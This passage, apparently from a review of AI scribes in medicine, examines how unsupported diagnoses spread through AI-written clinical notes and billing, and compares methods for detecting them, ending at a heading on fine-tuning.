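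The formula does not subtract cases in which only the control summary mentions the condition. Those cases would indicate how often two summaries differ by chance. They are probably rare, since the control chart shouldn't contain the condition.

The main reader, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, repeated 24.6 percent of related conditions and 16.1 percent of unrelated ones. The difference between the two could be chance. A second judge gave almost the same rates, 23.8 and 15.6 percent. Other readers varied a lot. The last column of the table gives the judge's accuracy score, out of five, for each reader's summaries of the original charts:

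| Reader | Related | Unrelated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (main) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

The two most accurate models also repeated the most overcalls, possibly because a better summariser misses less of what is in the chart, including what should not be there. But those two models belong to the same family, and Llama-4-Scout, the third most accurate, repeated few overcalls.

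A brief addition such as "possible ulcer" may also be less likely to spread than a full sentence about the same diagnosis. When a different model wrote the additions, the main reader repeated only 10.2 percent of related conditions and 8.3 percent of unrelated ones. That model typically added five or six words, compared with 16 for the original model. Additions of seven to twelve words spread at similar rates for the two models, 13.5 and 14.3 percent, though these subgroups were small.

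Almost all the repeated diagnoses kept their hedges, and in every setting the reader turned the condition into a confirmed diagnosis in at most 0.6 percent of pairs. This is only partly reassuring, because the prompt told the reader to hedge whatever the notes hedged, and a hospital's own tool may have no such instruction. The experiment also covered only one round of copying, while a real chart may go through many. And a hedge offers limited protection in US hospital billing, where coders treat a diagnosis that is still uncertain at discharge as established.

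The usual quality scores did not detect the problem. Liu and colleagues compared the summaries on similarity to the clinician's own summary and on an LLM judge's ratings of accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Only two of 70 comparisons showed a change distinguishable from zero, and both changes were tiny. With 95 percent intervals, three or four would be expected by chance alone. Like Faisal's composite, these scores rate the whole document and are too coarse to pick up one extra diagnosis.

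Comparing the summary with the chart would not expose the unsupported diagnosis either. The chart contained a hedged diagnosis, and the reader reproduced it with the hedge, as instructed, so the summary is faithful by the definition used for scribes. Nothing in the patient's records supported the diagnosis when it was first added, but once it was in the chart, the next document could rely on it as support.

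A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from an altered chart. In 22 of them, the clinician agreed with the judge about whether the diagnosis had spread. But only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses were genuine overcalls. Most of the other ten were reasonable possibilities given the record. The team had chosen conditions by their diagnosis codes and searched the notes for code titles and synonyms, which can miss a condition documented under another name. Some of the 24.6 percent is therefore models repeating possibilities that the chart supported.

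Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls spread, and the clinician judged that five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in the patient's care. These figures don't show how often overcalls spread, because the team chose half the sample from pairs in which the judge had found that the diagnosis spread. Only one reviewer assessed the harm, and in few cases, but the results suggest that a hedged diagnosis can do harm even if it is never stated more firmly.

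AI-written notes affected later summaries even when nobody planted a diagnosis. In a separate experiment, the team inserted AI summaries of earlier notes until they made up a quarter of the chart. The main reader's summaries of these charts contained about four more claims each than its summaries of charts padded with the same amount of copied human text, and the share of claims supported by the clinician's own summary was 3.7 percentage points lower. Rewording the copied notes with a model made little difference, so the effect came mainly from the content of the AI summaries. The extra claims are not necessarily false, since a clinician's summary leaves out many true details.

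The readers were all open-weight models that the team ran on its own computers, and the overcalls and AI notes were artificial. The results show that an overcall can spread, but not how many do so in hospitals today.

### From the note to the bill

A diagnosis in a note can also change what an insurer pays. US hospitals usually receive a set payment for an admission, based on the group of similar cases it belongs to. A secondary diagnosis can move the admission into a higher-paying group, even if nobody treats the condition. Insurers call the severity or complexity of billed cases *coding intensity*, and it has been rising.

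Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. They work for Blue Health Intelligence. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association and some of its member insurers own it, according to the trade publication BenefitsPRO (2026). Insurers pay hospital bills, so they have an interest in showing that the bills are too high.

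In the 10 percent of hospitals with the largest increases, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent. In the others it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 percent. The researchers selected the first group for its growth, so some of that contrast is expected. Those hospitals also started lower, which would fit the hospitals' explanation that they were catching up on diagnoses they used to leave out. But catching up alone doesn't explain why they finished higher than the rest.

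The most specific example is anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. At hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent of maternity admissions, while transfusions rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. Wennberg and colleagues see a mismatch between the recorded illness and the care. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) disagrees. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), he says doctors treat many such patients with iron or simply monitor them, so "the absence of a transfusion does not invalidate the diagnosis."

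That is a fair objection to using transfusions as the test, but one insurer also looked at patients' charts. It audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of admissions with the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent, and found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met clinical criteria for the condition. This is the strongest evidence in the analysis that some of the added diagnoses were unjustified. However, the insurer ran the audit itself, on an extreme case, and the published account omits the number of charts, the criteria, and whether an AI tool, a doctor or a coder first added the diagnosis.

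This analysis links AI to coding intensity only by timing, since coding intensity rose while hospitals were adopting scribes and coding software. The researchers list press releases announcing deals for these tools, but they don't compare hospitals that used them with hospitals that didn't. They also cite research showing that coding intensity was already rising between 2012 and 2019, before hospitals had these models. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* nevertheless gives national estimates of $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending that "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding.

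The outpatient evidence also lacks a comparison group of health systems without scribes. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* followed six systems that had announced the use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. Trilliant advises healthcare providers, insurers and drugmakers, according to HFMA.

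Bills were rising elsewhere too. Trilliant's earlier research found that one of those two levels for established patients rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of visits in doctors' offices generally between 2018 and 2023. The rules for choosing a level also changed in 2021 to put more weight on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the time spent. And a longer visit can justify a higher level without an extra diagnosis.

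Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it would require a conspiracy between software companies or among doctors at unrelated health systems. That may well be right, but it doesn't rule out error. A scribe that tends to state possible diagnoses as definite would do so in every hospital that bought it, without anyone planning it.

A better comparison, from the University of California, San Francisco, is between doctors who adopted AI scribes and doctors who didn't. Adopters billed 5.8 percent more units of work per week and saw 2.8 percent more patients, so about half of the billing increase came from extra visits and the rest from billing about 3 percent more per visit. Insurers refused the two groups' claims equally often. The researchers take this to suggest that the AI-generated notes met insurers' standards. The equal refusal rate is weaker evidence that the diagnoses were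 right, because an insurer can pay a claim without reading the note.

An article from Digital Health Insights reports that clinicians using a scribe at Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14 percent more of the diagnoses that insurers use to estimate how much a patient's care will cost. It also reports that the average number of documented diagnoses per encounter at Texas Oncology rose from 3.0 to 4.1. That is a large increase, but in a cancer clinic the added diagnoses could easily be conditions such as anaemia or nausea that doctors had always treated without listing them.

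Hospitals say this is what is happening. Stack argues that AI tools help clinicians identify conditions that were already in the record but poorly documented. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) adds that patients are older and sicker, that simpler cases have moved out of hospital, and that coding rules have changed. The association represents hospitals, which gain from higher payments. It cites a rise of about 5 percent in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. But hospitals calculate that index from the disputed billing groups, so more aggressive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

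The association also accuses insurers of inconsistency, since they benefit from describing their members as sick when the government pays them according to risk. It cites an estimate by a congressional advisory body that such coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. This is a good reason to distrust both sides' motives, but it doesn't show whether hospital notes are accurate.

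Claims data can't settle the argument, because a claim contains codes but not the conversation or the note. For example, "peptic ulcer disease" might appear on the bill for the man with stomach pain, at a clinic that seldom coded ulcers before it bought a scribe. The doctor may have told him he had an ulcer, and the scribe recorded what earlier notes would have omitted. The doctor may instead have reached the diagnosis without saying it and been glad to find it in the draft. Or the model may have inferred it and the doctor signed without noticing. The code is the same in all three cases. Even a chart audit can show only whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, not whether the doctor or the model made it first.

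According to Digital Health Insights, Cigna began reducing many claims for mid-level and high-level visits by one level in October 2025 unless the documentation clearly supports the higher code. The hospital association objects that insurers often make such cuts without reviewing the medical records. Under this policy, doctors can lose money whether their notes have become more complete or their scribe exaggerates.

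### Who is supposed to catch it

Trilliant argues that auditing these claims should be easy because AI scribes create a digital record of every encounter. But the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, warns in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) that some tools may not store the recordings and transcripts, which limits how far healthcare providers can check the notes independently. Without the recording, nobody can later establish whether the doctor mentioned an ulcer.

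GAO found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy and called the overall effect on health spending uncertain. It noted that errors could harm patients and make payments too high or too low. It asked what information policymakers need and how federal agencies and insurers could oversee the tools, but did not recommend specific rules.

Official approval does not guarantee that an AI scribe is accurate. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (Ars Technica, May 2026) reported on an audit of scribes that Ontario's government had recommended to doctors. The auditor general reviewed tests with simulated consultations and found that the scribes regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or hallucinated information.

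Under the MHRA's July 2026 guidance in the UK, a scribe that only summarises loses its exemption from the device rules if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even if it works exactly like an exempt one. A product designed to save notes and order tests without a clinician's review is also a device. That review is the main safeguard for exempt products.

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that scribes are "inference machines" because they judge what is relevant enough to include and what it means. The college points out that the NHS previously required suppliers to register their scribes as low-risk medical devices before joining its list of approved suppliers. It argues that the new guidance will shift more of the responsibility for a harmful note to individual clinicians and their hospitals.

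The college's description fits the stomach-pain note well, because the model that wrote it inferred two diagnoses. But registration alone would not have prevented this. Checking how often such inferences reach signed notes would help more, and the college also calls for systems to detect harm.

Healthwatch England wants regulators to agree on national standards, including what clinicians must check in an AI summary and how. It also wants patients to know whom to contact if they find an error. In its poll, 69 percent of people said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the content. A professional who checked the draft might still have missed the ulcer entry, which looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't compare it with what was said.

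Britain may still change its rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* in September 2026, and a government response is to follow. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*, the recommendations include continuous monitoring of AI-enabled medical devices in real use and public access to safety information. If that monitoring covers only medical devices, it will exclude the scribes that the MHRA has exempted.

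## How can unsupported diagnoses be detected in clinical text?

Checking clinical text by hand is slow. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians compared statements from hospital summaries with the patients' records. This took 1,618 hours, nearly two and a half minutes per judgement, and a single note can contain thirty statements. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the checking. Some detectors compare a note with its source, while others examine a language model's inner workings for signs that the source had little influence on a passage. Both kinds are better at finding text that departs from the source than at telling whether a diagnosis is a fair inference.

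### Checking one claim at a time

VeriFact, the system that Chung and colleagues built, checks a text in four steps:

1. **Split the text into claims.** A language model rewrites each passage as simple sentences that each assert one thing. "Takes Zestril for high blood pressure" becomes "The patient takes Zestril" and "The patient has high blood pressure".
2. **Find the relevant parts of the source.** VeriFact splits the patient's earlier notes in the same way and stores the results as a searchable list of facts. For each claim it retrieves up to 50 facts, searching by meaning and, in its better versions, also by shared words.
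3. **Give a verdict.** An LLM judge reads the claim beside the retrieved facts and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed. "Not supported" covers claims that the record contradicts or backs only in part, and "not addressed" covers claims that the record doesn't mention.
4. **Add up the verdicts.** The share of claims without full support is:

unsupported rate = (N + A) / (S + N + A)

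Here S is the number of supported claims, N the number not supported and A the number not addressed.

One of the summaries concerned a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split it into 30 claims and found support for 27. The record did not address the claim that he had been vomiting. The judge labelled the other two claims "not supported". One was that he was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, when nurses had written that the tube was for a procedure. The other was that he had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The unsupported rate counts all three claims, so it was 3 of 30, or 10 percent.

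The cardiomyopathy looks like an unstated diagnosis, because the retrieved facts described extensive heart trouble but did not name that condition. By the team's own definitions, the label should have been "not addressed", but Chung and colleagues found that VeriFact tends to label such cases "not supported". The difference matters because a doctor reading the results would correct a contradicted diagnosis but might want to keep one that is new to the record.

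A properly documented diagnosis can also look unsupported because the search failed to retrieve the relevant facts from the record. When the team raised the number of retrieved facts from 5 to 50 in one version of the system, agreement with clinicians rose from 0.63 to 0.87 on a scale that corrects for chance. Missed facts are less of a problem when checking an AI scribe, because a judge can usually read a whole consultation transcript at once.

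Splitting a summary into separate claims can also introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, then several conditions that the tests had not found. From this the model extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes. Doctors don't use heart ultrasounds to look for eye infections, and the original sentence did not link that test to that condition.

### Shared words and assertion status

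Older automatic scores skip these steps and compare wording, so they barely penalise a model for dropping "possible" or "no" from a diagnosis. ROUGE-1, for example, counts the single words that two texts share. If a doctor's reference note says "possible peptic ulcer disease" and the model writes "peptic ulcer disease", the model's three words all appear among the reference's four, which gives a combined score of 0.86 out of 1. The score would be the same if the reference said "no peptic ulcer disease". "Denies dysphagia" and "swallowing is fine" mean the same thing but share no words, so a correct translation of one into the other scores zero.

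Many newer detectors test for *entailment*. A source entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source is. "I take Zestril for my high blood pressure" entails that the patient has hypertension. Daily ibuprofen use and burning pain after meals may strongly suggest an ulcer, but they do not entail one. Entailment is therefore a strict standard, close to literal grounding, but it allows paraphrase.

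A detector also has to check that each diagnosis has the same assertion status in the note as in the source. For the stomach-pain note, the comparison would look like this:

| Condition | Status in the consultation | Status in the note | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | Present | Present | Yes |
| Vomiting | Absent | Absent | Yes |
| *H. pylori* | Possible | Possible ("rule out") | Yes |
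| Ulcers | Father's | Father's | Yes |
| Ulcers | Possible result of *H. pylori* | Patient's, present | No |
| Reflux disease | Not mentioned | Present | No |

A diagnosis's status, such as suspected or confirmed, can be lost before anyone checks it against the source. When Chung and colleagues split clinicians' own summaries into ordinary sentences, 19.8 percent could not be judged true or false. Most of these were fragments or vague, but some were instructions or questions that expressed a clinician's uncertainty. When a language model rewrote the same summaries as claims, the share fell to 0.4 percent. Claims are easier to check, but a model that turns "ulcer?" into a statement could easily drop the uncertainty. A safer design would record the condition, the person it applies to and its status in separate fields, and compare each one with the source.

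### How closely VeriFact matches clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a critical care database. Each patient had two accounts of the hospital stay, one by a clinician and one by the language model Llama 3.1 70B. Three clinicians labelled every statement, and the majority label became the reference. If all three disagreed, further clinicians chose the label. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final version of the data, which contains 13,070 statements.

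Fox and colleagues report that the best version of VeriFact agreed with the reference on 93.2 percent of statements in the model-written summaries (95 percent interval, 92.3 to 94.0). The 2025 preprint gave 92.7 percent. HLTH (2026), a health industry outlet, describes this as outperforming clinicians, whose highest agreement with one another was 88.5 percent.

That comparison is unfair to the clinicians. In the preprint, their 88.5 percent was for short claims, while VeriFact's best result was for whole sentences. On short claims VeriFact scored 88.8 percent. More importantly, the clinicians' figure measures how often individual clinicians agreed with each other, while VeriFact's measures how often it agreed with the majority. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. If pairs agree 88.5 percent of the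 time, the average clinician matches the majority about 94 percent of the time. For whole sentences the same arithmetic gives about 92 percent. This method slightly favours the clinicians, since each one's vote helps to form the majority. VeriFact seems roughly as good as one clinician on whole sentences and somewhat worse on short claims. It would still be useful, since software can check every summary.

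Clinicians often disagreed about the statements that matter most for over-inference. Among statements that at least one of the three clinicians labelled "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31 to 34 percent of the time. A two-to-one split gives pairwise agreement of exactly one third, so one clinician must have disagreed with the other two in most of these cases. Few statements split three ways, so all three clinicians probably agreed on "not supported" in fewer than one in ten. High overall agreement can therefore come mainly from plainly supported statements, and the majority label for a doubtful diagnosis may hide a real dispute.

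In the preprint, the same model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims, though with different instructions for each task. A model that connects ibuprofen with ulcers when it writes a note may accept the same connection when it checks one. The 2026 release also includes verdicts from Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models, so researchers could test whether a judge is more lenient towards text written by models in its own family.

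VeriFact also treats the patient's record as true. Chung and colleagues point out that it can retrieve a mistaken entry from old notes as fact, even after someone has corrected the mistake. It would therefore accept text that repeats an unfounded diagnosis already in the chart. It has the opposite problem with human-written summaries, whose writers knew things missing from the available notes. Agreement on these summaries fell to about 79 percent, even when the only labels were "supported" and "not supported". A doctor who adds a correct diagnosis that nobody stated would probably trigger a false alarm.

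### Errors made to order

Natural errors are rare and hard to count, so BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) created errors deliberately in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*. They started with consultation transcripts and the matching SOAP notes. A language model picked some facts from each note and rewrote the transcript to remove every mention of them, leaving the note unchanged. If the transcript no longer mentions knee pain, for instance, "knee pain" in the note becomes an unsupported claim. Medical scribes then checked all 570 altered transcripts and corrected 428 lines.

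With this method the researchers know exactly how many facts in each note lack support, and what kind they are. Diagnosis is one of seven categories, which also include symptoms, examination findings and treatment plan. But removing a diagnosis from a conversation doesn't necessarily remove the evidence for it. If the model deleted every mention of an ulcer but left in the burning pain and the ibuprofen, the ulcer in the note would count as an error even though many clinicians would infer it.

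The team also collected naturally occurring errors from consultation summaries written by four language models. Clinical scribes sorted statements from the summaries into hallucinations, inferences, misunderstandings and statements with no factual error. This is one of the few datasets with a separate label for inference. But for the main test, BN and colleagues combined the first three categories, so a detector got the same credit for flagging a reasonable inference as for flagging a hallucination.

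A good detector's score should rise or fall steadily with the number of errors in a note. BN and colleagues measured this with the correlation between the two, ignoring its sign, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Serious errors here are all those that don't concern age or sex:

| Detector | How it works | Removed facts | Natural errors | Serious natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
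| ROUGE-1 | Shared words | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| BERTScore | Similar meaning, word by word | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| SummaC (basic version) | Entailment | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| AlignScore | Entailment | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| FENICE | Several methods combined | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| LLM judge, one prompt | Counts unsupported facts | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| LLM judge, one prompt | Lists unsupported facts | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
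| LLM judge, several prompts | Compares lists of facts from note and transcript | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The general-purpose detectors in the upper part of the table performed poorly. FENICE was the best detector on the artificial errors but almost useless on the natural ones, so a detector that finds artificial errors may not find natural ones. The rewriting may leave traces in the transcript that a detector can pick up, although the team did not establish this.

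The LLM judge that compared two lists of facts worked best, and replacing it with a simple measure of similarity between facts worked about as well. BN and colleagues are generous in saying that their LLM-based detectors "generalize well" to real errors, because a correlation of 0.36 between scores and the number of errors accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in that number. The correlation also shows only that notes with more errors tended to get worse scores, not that the detector flagged the right statements.

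Checking the note's facts against the full transcript worked less well than checking them against a list of facts extracted from the transcript (0.16 compared with 0.36 on natural errors). The researchers suggest that this is because the judge has less to search through in a short list.

### Measuring attention to the source

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it produces each one, it gives a numerical weight, called attention, to every earlier token, including those in the source. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, use these weights to estimate how well the source supports each sentence. The estimate takes a few steps:

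1. Divide the source into sentences.
2. For each token the model writes, average its attention to each source token across all of the model's layers and attention heads (the parallel units that calculate the weights).
3. Add up the averaged attention within each source sentence and keep the largest total. This is the token's support score.
4. Combine the token scores for each written sentence, for example by taking their mean.

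In symbols, the score for token t is:

c(t) = max over source sentences S of Σ a(t, i), for all tokens i in S

where a(t, i) is the averaged attention from token t to source token i. If a token's totals for three source sentences are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.005, its score is 0.03. The idea is that a supported sentence draws heavily on a particular passage, while an invented one spreads its attention thinly.

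In one of the team's examples, a patient sees a doctor about a cough and anxiety over exams. After some questions, the doctor diagnoses diabetes insipidus, a disorder that makes people pass large amounts of urine. The doctor never connected the diagnosis with the cough, but the model Qwen3-8B wrote in its summary that the cough was probably a secondary symptom of the underlying condition. That sentence scored 0.015, the lowest in the summary, compared with 0.025 for the opening sentence about the cough and the exams. The invented connection could lead a later reader to stop looking for a lung problem.

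Another summary describes a patient with weight gain and infertility whose doctor diagnosed acanthosis nigricans (dark patches of skin). The model added that this condition is often linked to polycystic ovary syndrome, which nobody had mentioned, and that the syndrome might explain the infertility. The added sentence also had the lowest score in its summary, 0.016.

These examples make the attention score look better than its overall results for the same model. Yan and colleagues tested 3,265 dialogues and radiology reports, and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, label the summary sentences. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful sentence looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing would score 0.5. The attention score reached 0.77 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model with medical training, but only 0.59 for Qwen3-8B, which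 wrote both of the summaries above. Measuring how similar each sentence was to the source gave 0.76 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and 0.70 for Qwen3-8B.

The scores also fell steadily from the first sentence to the last in both dialogue examples. Yan and colleagues attribute this to attention being spread more thinly as a text gets longer. If so, a late sentence will score low partly because of its position. The Assessment comes third in a SOAP note, so diagnoses could get low scores whether or not the source supports them. The obvious test is to measure how well a sentence's position alone predicts errors.

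High attention doesn't prove support either, as the researchers acknowledge. When a model writes "peptic ulcer disease" for the man with stomach pain, its attention might well concentrate on the sentence about his father's ulcers. The diagnosis would then get a high score based on the wrong person's history.

Yan and colleagues use the score in an *abstention rule*, which withholds the lowest-scoring sentences and sends them to a clinician for review. For the medical model, withholding 20 percent of the sentences raised the share of faithful sentences among the rest from 61.7 to 72.6 percent. At those rates, a batch of 1,000 sentences would contain 383 unfaithful ones. The rule would withhold 200 sentences, about 164 of them unfaithful, and leave 219 unfaithful sentences in place. A clinician would find that most of the withheld sentences deserved review but couldn't assume that the remaining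 text was safe. Even when the rule withheld 60 percent of the sentences, about one in five of those left was unfaithful. The rule barely helped for Qwen3-8B.

The method adds almost no computation, but it needs access to the attention weights of the model that wrote the text. Hospitals that buy a finished AI scribe are unlikely to have that access.

### Running the note through a model twice

*Reverse probing* can check text by any author, including a human one. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, feed an existing summary through a language model twice, once with the source in front of it and once without. The model writes nothing. At each token, the researchers record how probable the model considered the token that actually comes next. One of their measures is:

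change = log p(with source) − log p(without source)

Suppose the model gives "ibuprofen" a probability of 0.60 with the transcript and 0.02 without it. The log probability changes by ln 30, or about 3.4, so the source made a large difference. A change of zero could mean that the word was invented or that the grammar made it predictable. For example, "disease" is likely after "peptic ulcer" with or without a transcript.

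No single measure is enough, so Xiao and colleagues collect up to 454 measures for each token from smaller models and 886 from larger ones. These include changes in probability, attention to the source, the model's internal activity at each layer, the probabilities of neighbouring tokens and whether the token is a medical term. A separate classifier learns which combinations of them are associated with unsupported text. It learns from 200 patient summaries, half written by doctors and half by language models, in which two medical experts working with Hegselmann and colleagues had marked the unsupported passages.

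Unsupported tokens are rare in these summaries, at 7.3 percent of the doctors' text and 2.1 percent of the models' text. Xiao and colleagues therefore rely on AUPRC, which is roughly the share of flagged tokens that are truly unsupported, averaged over stricter and looser settings of the detector. A detector that guessed would score about the same as the share of unsupported tokens. Here are results for three of the six models that the researchers probed, next to the best of eight existing methods on the same model:

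| Model probed | Doctors' summaries: reverse probing | Best existing method | Models' summaries: reverse probing | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The improvement is large for the doctors' summaries but much smaller for the models' summaries, which are closer to what an AI scribe produces. Part of the improvement comes from training on the experts' marks, which the existing methods did not use. The test sets are also tiny. The one for model-written summaries contains a fifth of the 100 summaries, or 20, with about 23 marked passages at an average of 1.14 each. Xiao and colleagues do not break the results down by type of error, so it is unknown how well the method finds unsupported diagnoses.

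The most consistently useful signal was how much the source changed the model's raw scores for all possible next words, followed by the probabilities of neighbouring tokens. Knowing whether a word named a disease or a drug hardly helped.

The general-purpose Mistral-7B gave the best results in both sets, but Yan and colleagues got better results from a medical model. Xiao and colleagues suggest that medical training makes models too confident about medical text, which would hide the signal. Yan and colleagues suggest that it focuses attention more sharply. Both explanations are guesses, and the studies used different signals, texts and models, so it is too early to choose a detector's model on either basis.

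Reverse probing takes under 20 minutes for 100 summaries, compared with seven to eight hours for methods that ask a model to generate many alternative texts. But a large change in a word's probability can't distinguish a diagnosis the source states from one it merely suggests. A transcript that mentions burning pain and ibuprofen makes "ulcer" much more likely, whether or not anyone states the diagnosis. The classifier may learn to compensate, but nobody has tested this.

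### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of sentences. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of unsupported sentences (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 percent of supported ones (its specificity). Both figures are assumptions. In 10,000 sentences it would give these results:

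| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 132 | 493 | 625 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 9,360 | 9,375 |
| Total | 147 | 9,853 | 10,000 |

Only 132 of the 625 flags, or about 21 percent, would be correct. The general formula, with p as the share of sentences that are unsupported, is:

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

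Notes in that study averaged 29 sentences. At that length, a doctor would see nearly two flags per note and find a real error among them in about one note in three. That might be tolerable, since checking two sentences is quicker than checking 29, and only about one in 640 unflagged sentences would be unsupported. But a doctor who finds that four flags out of five are wrong may soon stop reading them.

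Reducing false alarms increases the share of correct flags far more than catching the last few errors does. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share only to 23 percent, while improving specificity from 95 to 99 percent would raise it to 57 percent.

The problem is worse for diagnoses alone. The same study found about 20 major hallucinations in the Assessment among 12,999 sentences, or 0.15 percent. If the detector searched whole notes for errors that rare, only about 3 percent of its flags would be correct. Checking only sentences that contain a diagnosis would help, because far fewer sentences could trigger false alarms.

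This also explains why the abstention rule looked so precise. At a 20 percent cut-off, it caught about 43 percent of the unfaithful sentences and passed about 94 percent of the faithful ones. About 82 percent of its flags were correct because 38 percent of the sentences were unfaithful. If the rule performed the same way on notes with an error rate of 1.47 percent, only about 10 percent of its flags would be correct. To judge a claim about a detector's precision, a buyer needs to know what share of the test sentences contained errors.

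### Which methods can recognise a fair inference?

Most of these detectors measure how far the text departs from its source, crudely in the case of word overlap and strictly in the case of entailment. The attention score and reverse probing measure how much the source seems to have influenced the text, which helps find pure inventions but does little to show whether an inference is sound. Even the experts' marks used to train reverse probing follow the source closely. For one patient with double vision, the source mentioned a suspected loss of blood supply, and a doctor's summary placed it in a nerve to the eye muscles. The experts marked the location as unsupported, though the doctor may well have known it.

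A checker can accept some inferences if it has access to medical knowledge. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns a claim into a database query over the patient's record and a collection of medical facts. Given the claim that a patient received a vasodilator (a drug that widens blood vessels), the system finds nitroprusside in the record, confirms that it is a vasodilator, and accepts the claim. This works because every dose of nitroprusside is a dose of a vasodilator. Ibuprofen only sometimes causes an ulcer, so the same method can't settle that diagnosis.

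Detectors can also check whether a diagnosis makes medical sense without comparing it to the source. *MedHal* (2025), a dataset for training hallucination detectors, includes a test set of clinical notes into which medical students had inserted errors, including wrong diagnoses. A detector that does well on these notes can identify a diagnosis that doesn't fit the findings, but it would probably accept an ulcer diagnosis that fits them, even if the doctor hadn't made it.

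Of these detectors, only an LLM judge can weigh the strength of the evidence directly, because it can be instructed to consider whether a clinician would draw the inference. Vachhani and colleagues gave their inference-aware judge such an instruction. The verdict then depends heavily on the instruction's wording, as the strict and lenient reviews by Fox and colleagues showed. A judge could instead assess separately whether anyone stated the diagnosis and how strongly the source supports it. It would then mark the ulcer "not stated, possible", which is the information labelled inference requires.

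Researchers could begin testing such a judge on existing data. BN and colleagues have published part of their scribes' annotations, which label inferences separately from hallucinations and misunderstandings. A judge that recognises fair inferences should flag the hallucinations much more often than the inferences. But the scribes' labels don't distinguish sound inferences from unsound ones, so clinicians would still have to grade the inferences and, preferably, record how often they disagreed.

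## Does fine-tuning reduce unsupported diagnoses?

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for one job, such as writing clinical notes. It can reduce or increase unsupported diagnoses, depending mainly on what the examples contain. In the most direct comparison so far, training a model on doctors' own summaries roughly doubled its errors, while training it to prefer corrected summaries cut them by about half.

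### What doctors' texts teach a model

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning. The model receives a source and a finished text, and training adjusts the model to make that text more probable. For each example, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(word | source, earlier words)

The loss is a sum over every word of the finished text, with each word weighted equally. If a doctor wrote "peptic ulcer disease" without having said it, the model still lowers the loss by giving those words a high probability, even if the transcript doesn't support them.

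Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, compared doctors' hospital summaries with the notes from the same admissions. About 40 percent of the medical terms in an average summary did not appear in the notes. That figure covers treatments as well as diagnoses.

The same problem affects pairs of transcripts and notes. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, studied 45 rehabilitation sessions and split the therapists' notes into 862 claims. Five LLM judges decided by majority vote that the transcripts did not support 475 of them (55 percent). Rehabilitation is probably an extreme case, because therapists see or measure much of what they write down, such as how a patient walks, and nobody says it aloud.

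### Training on cleaned summaries

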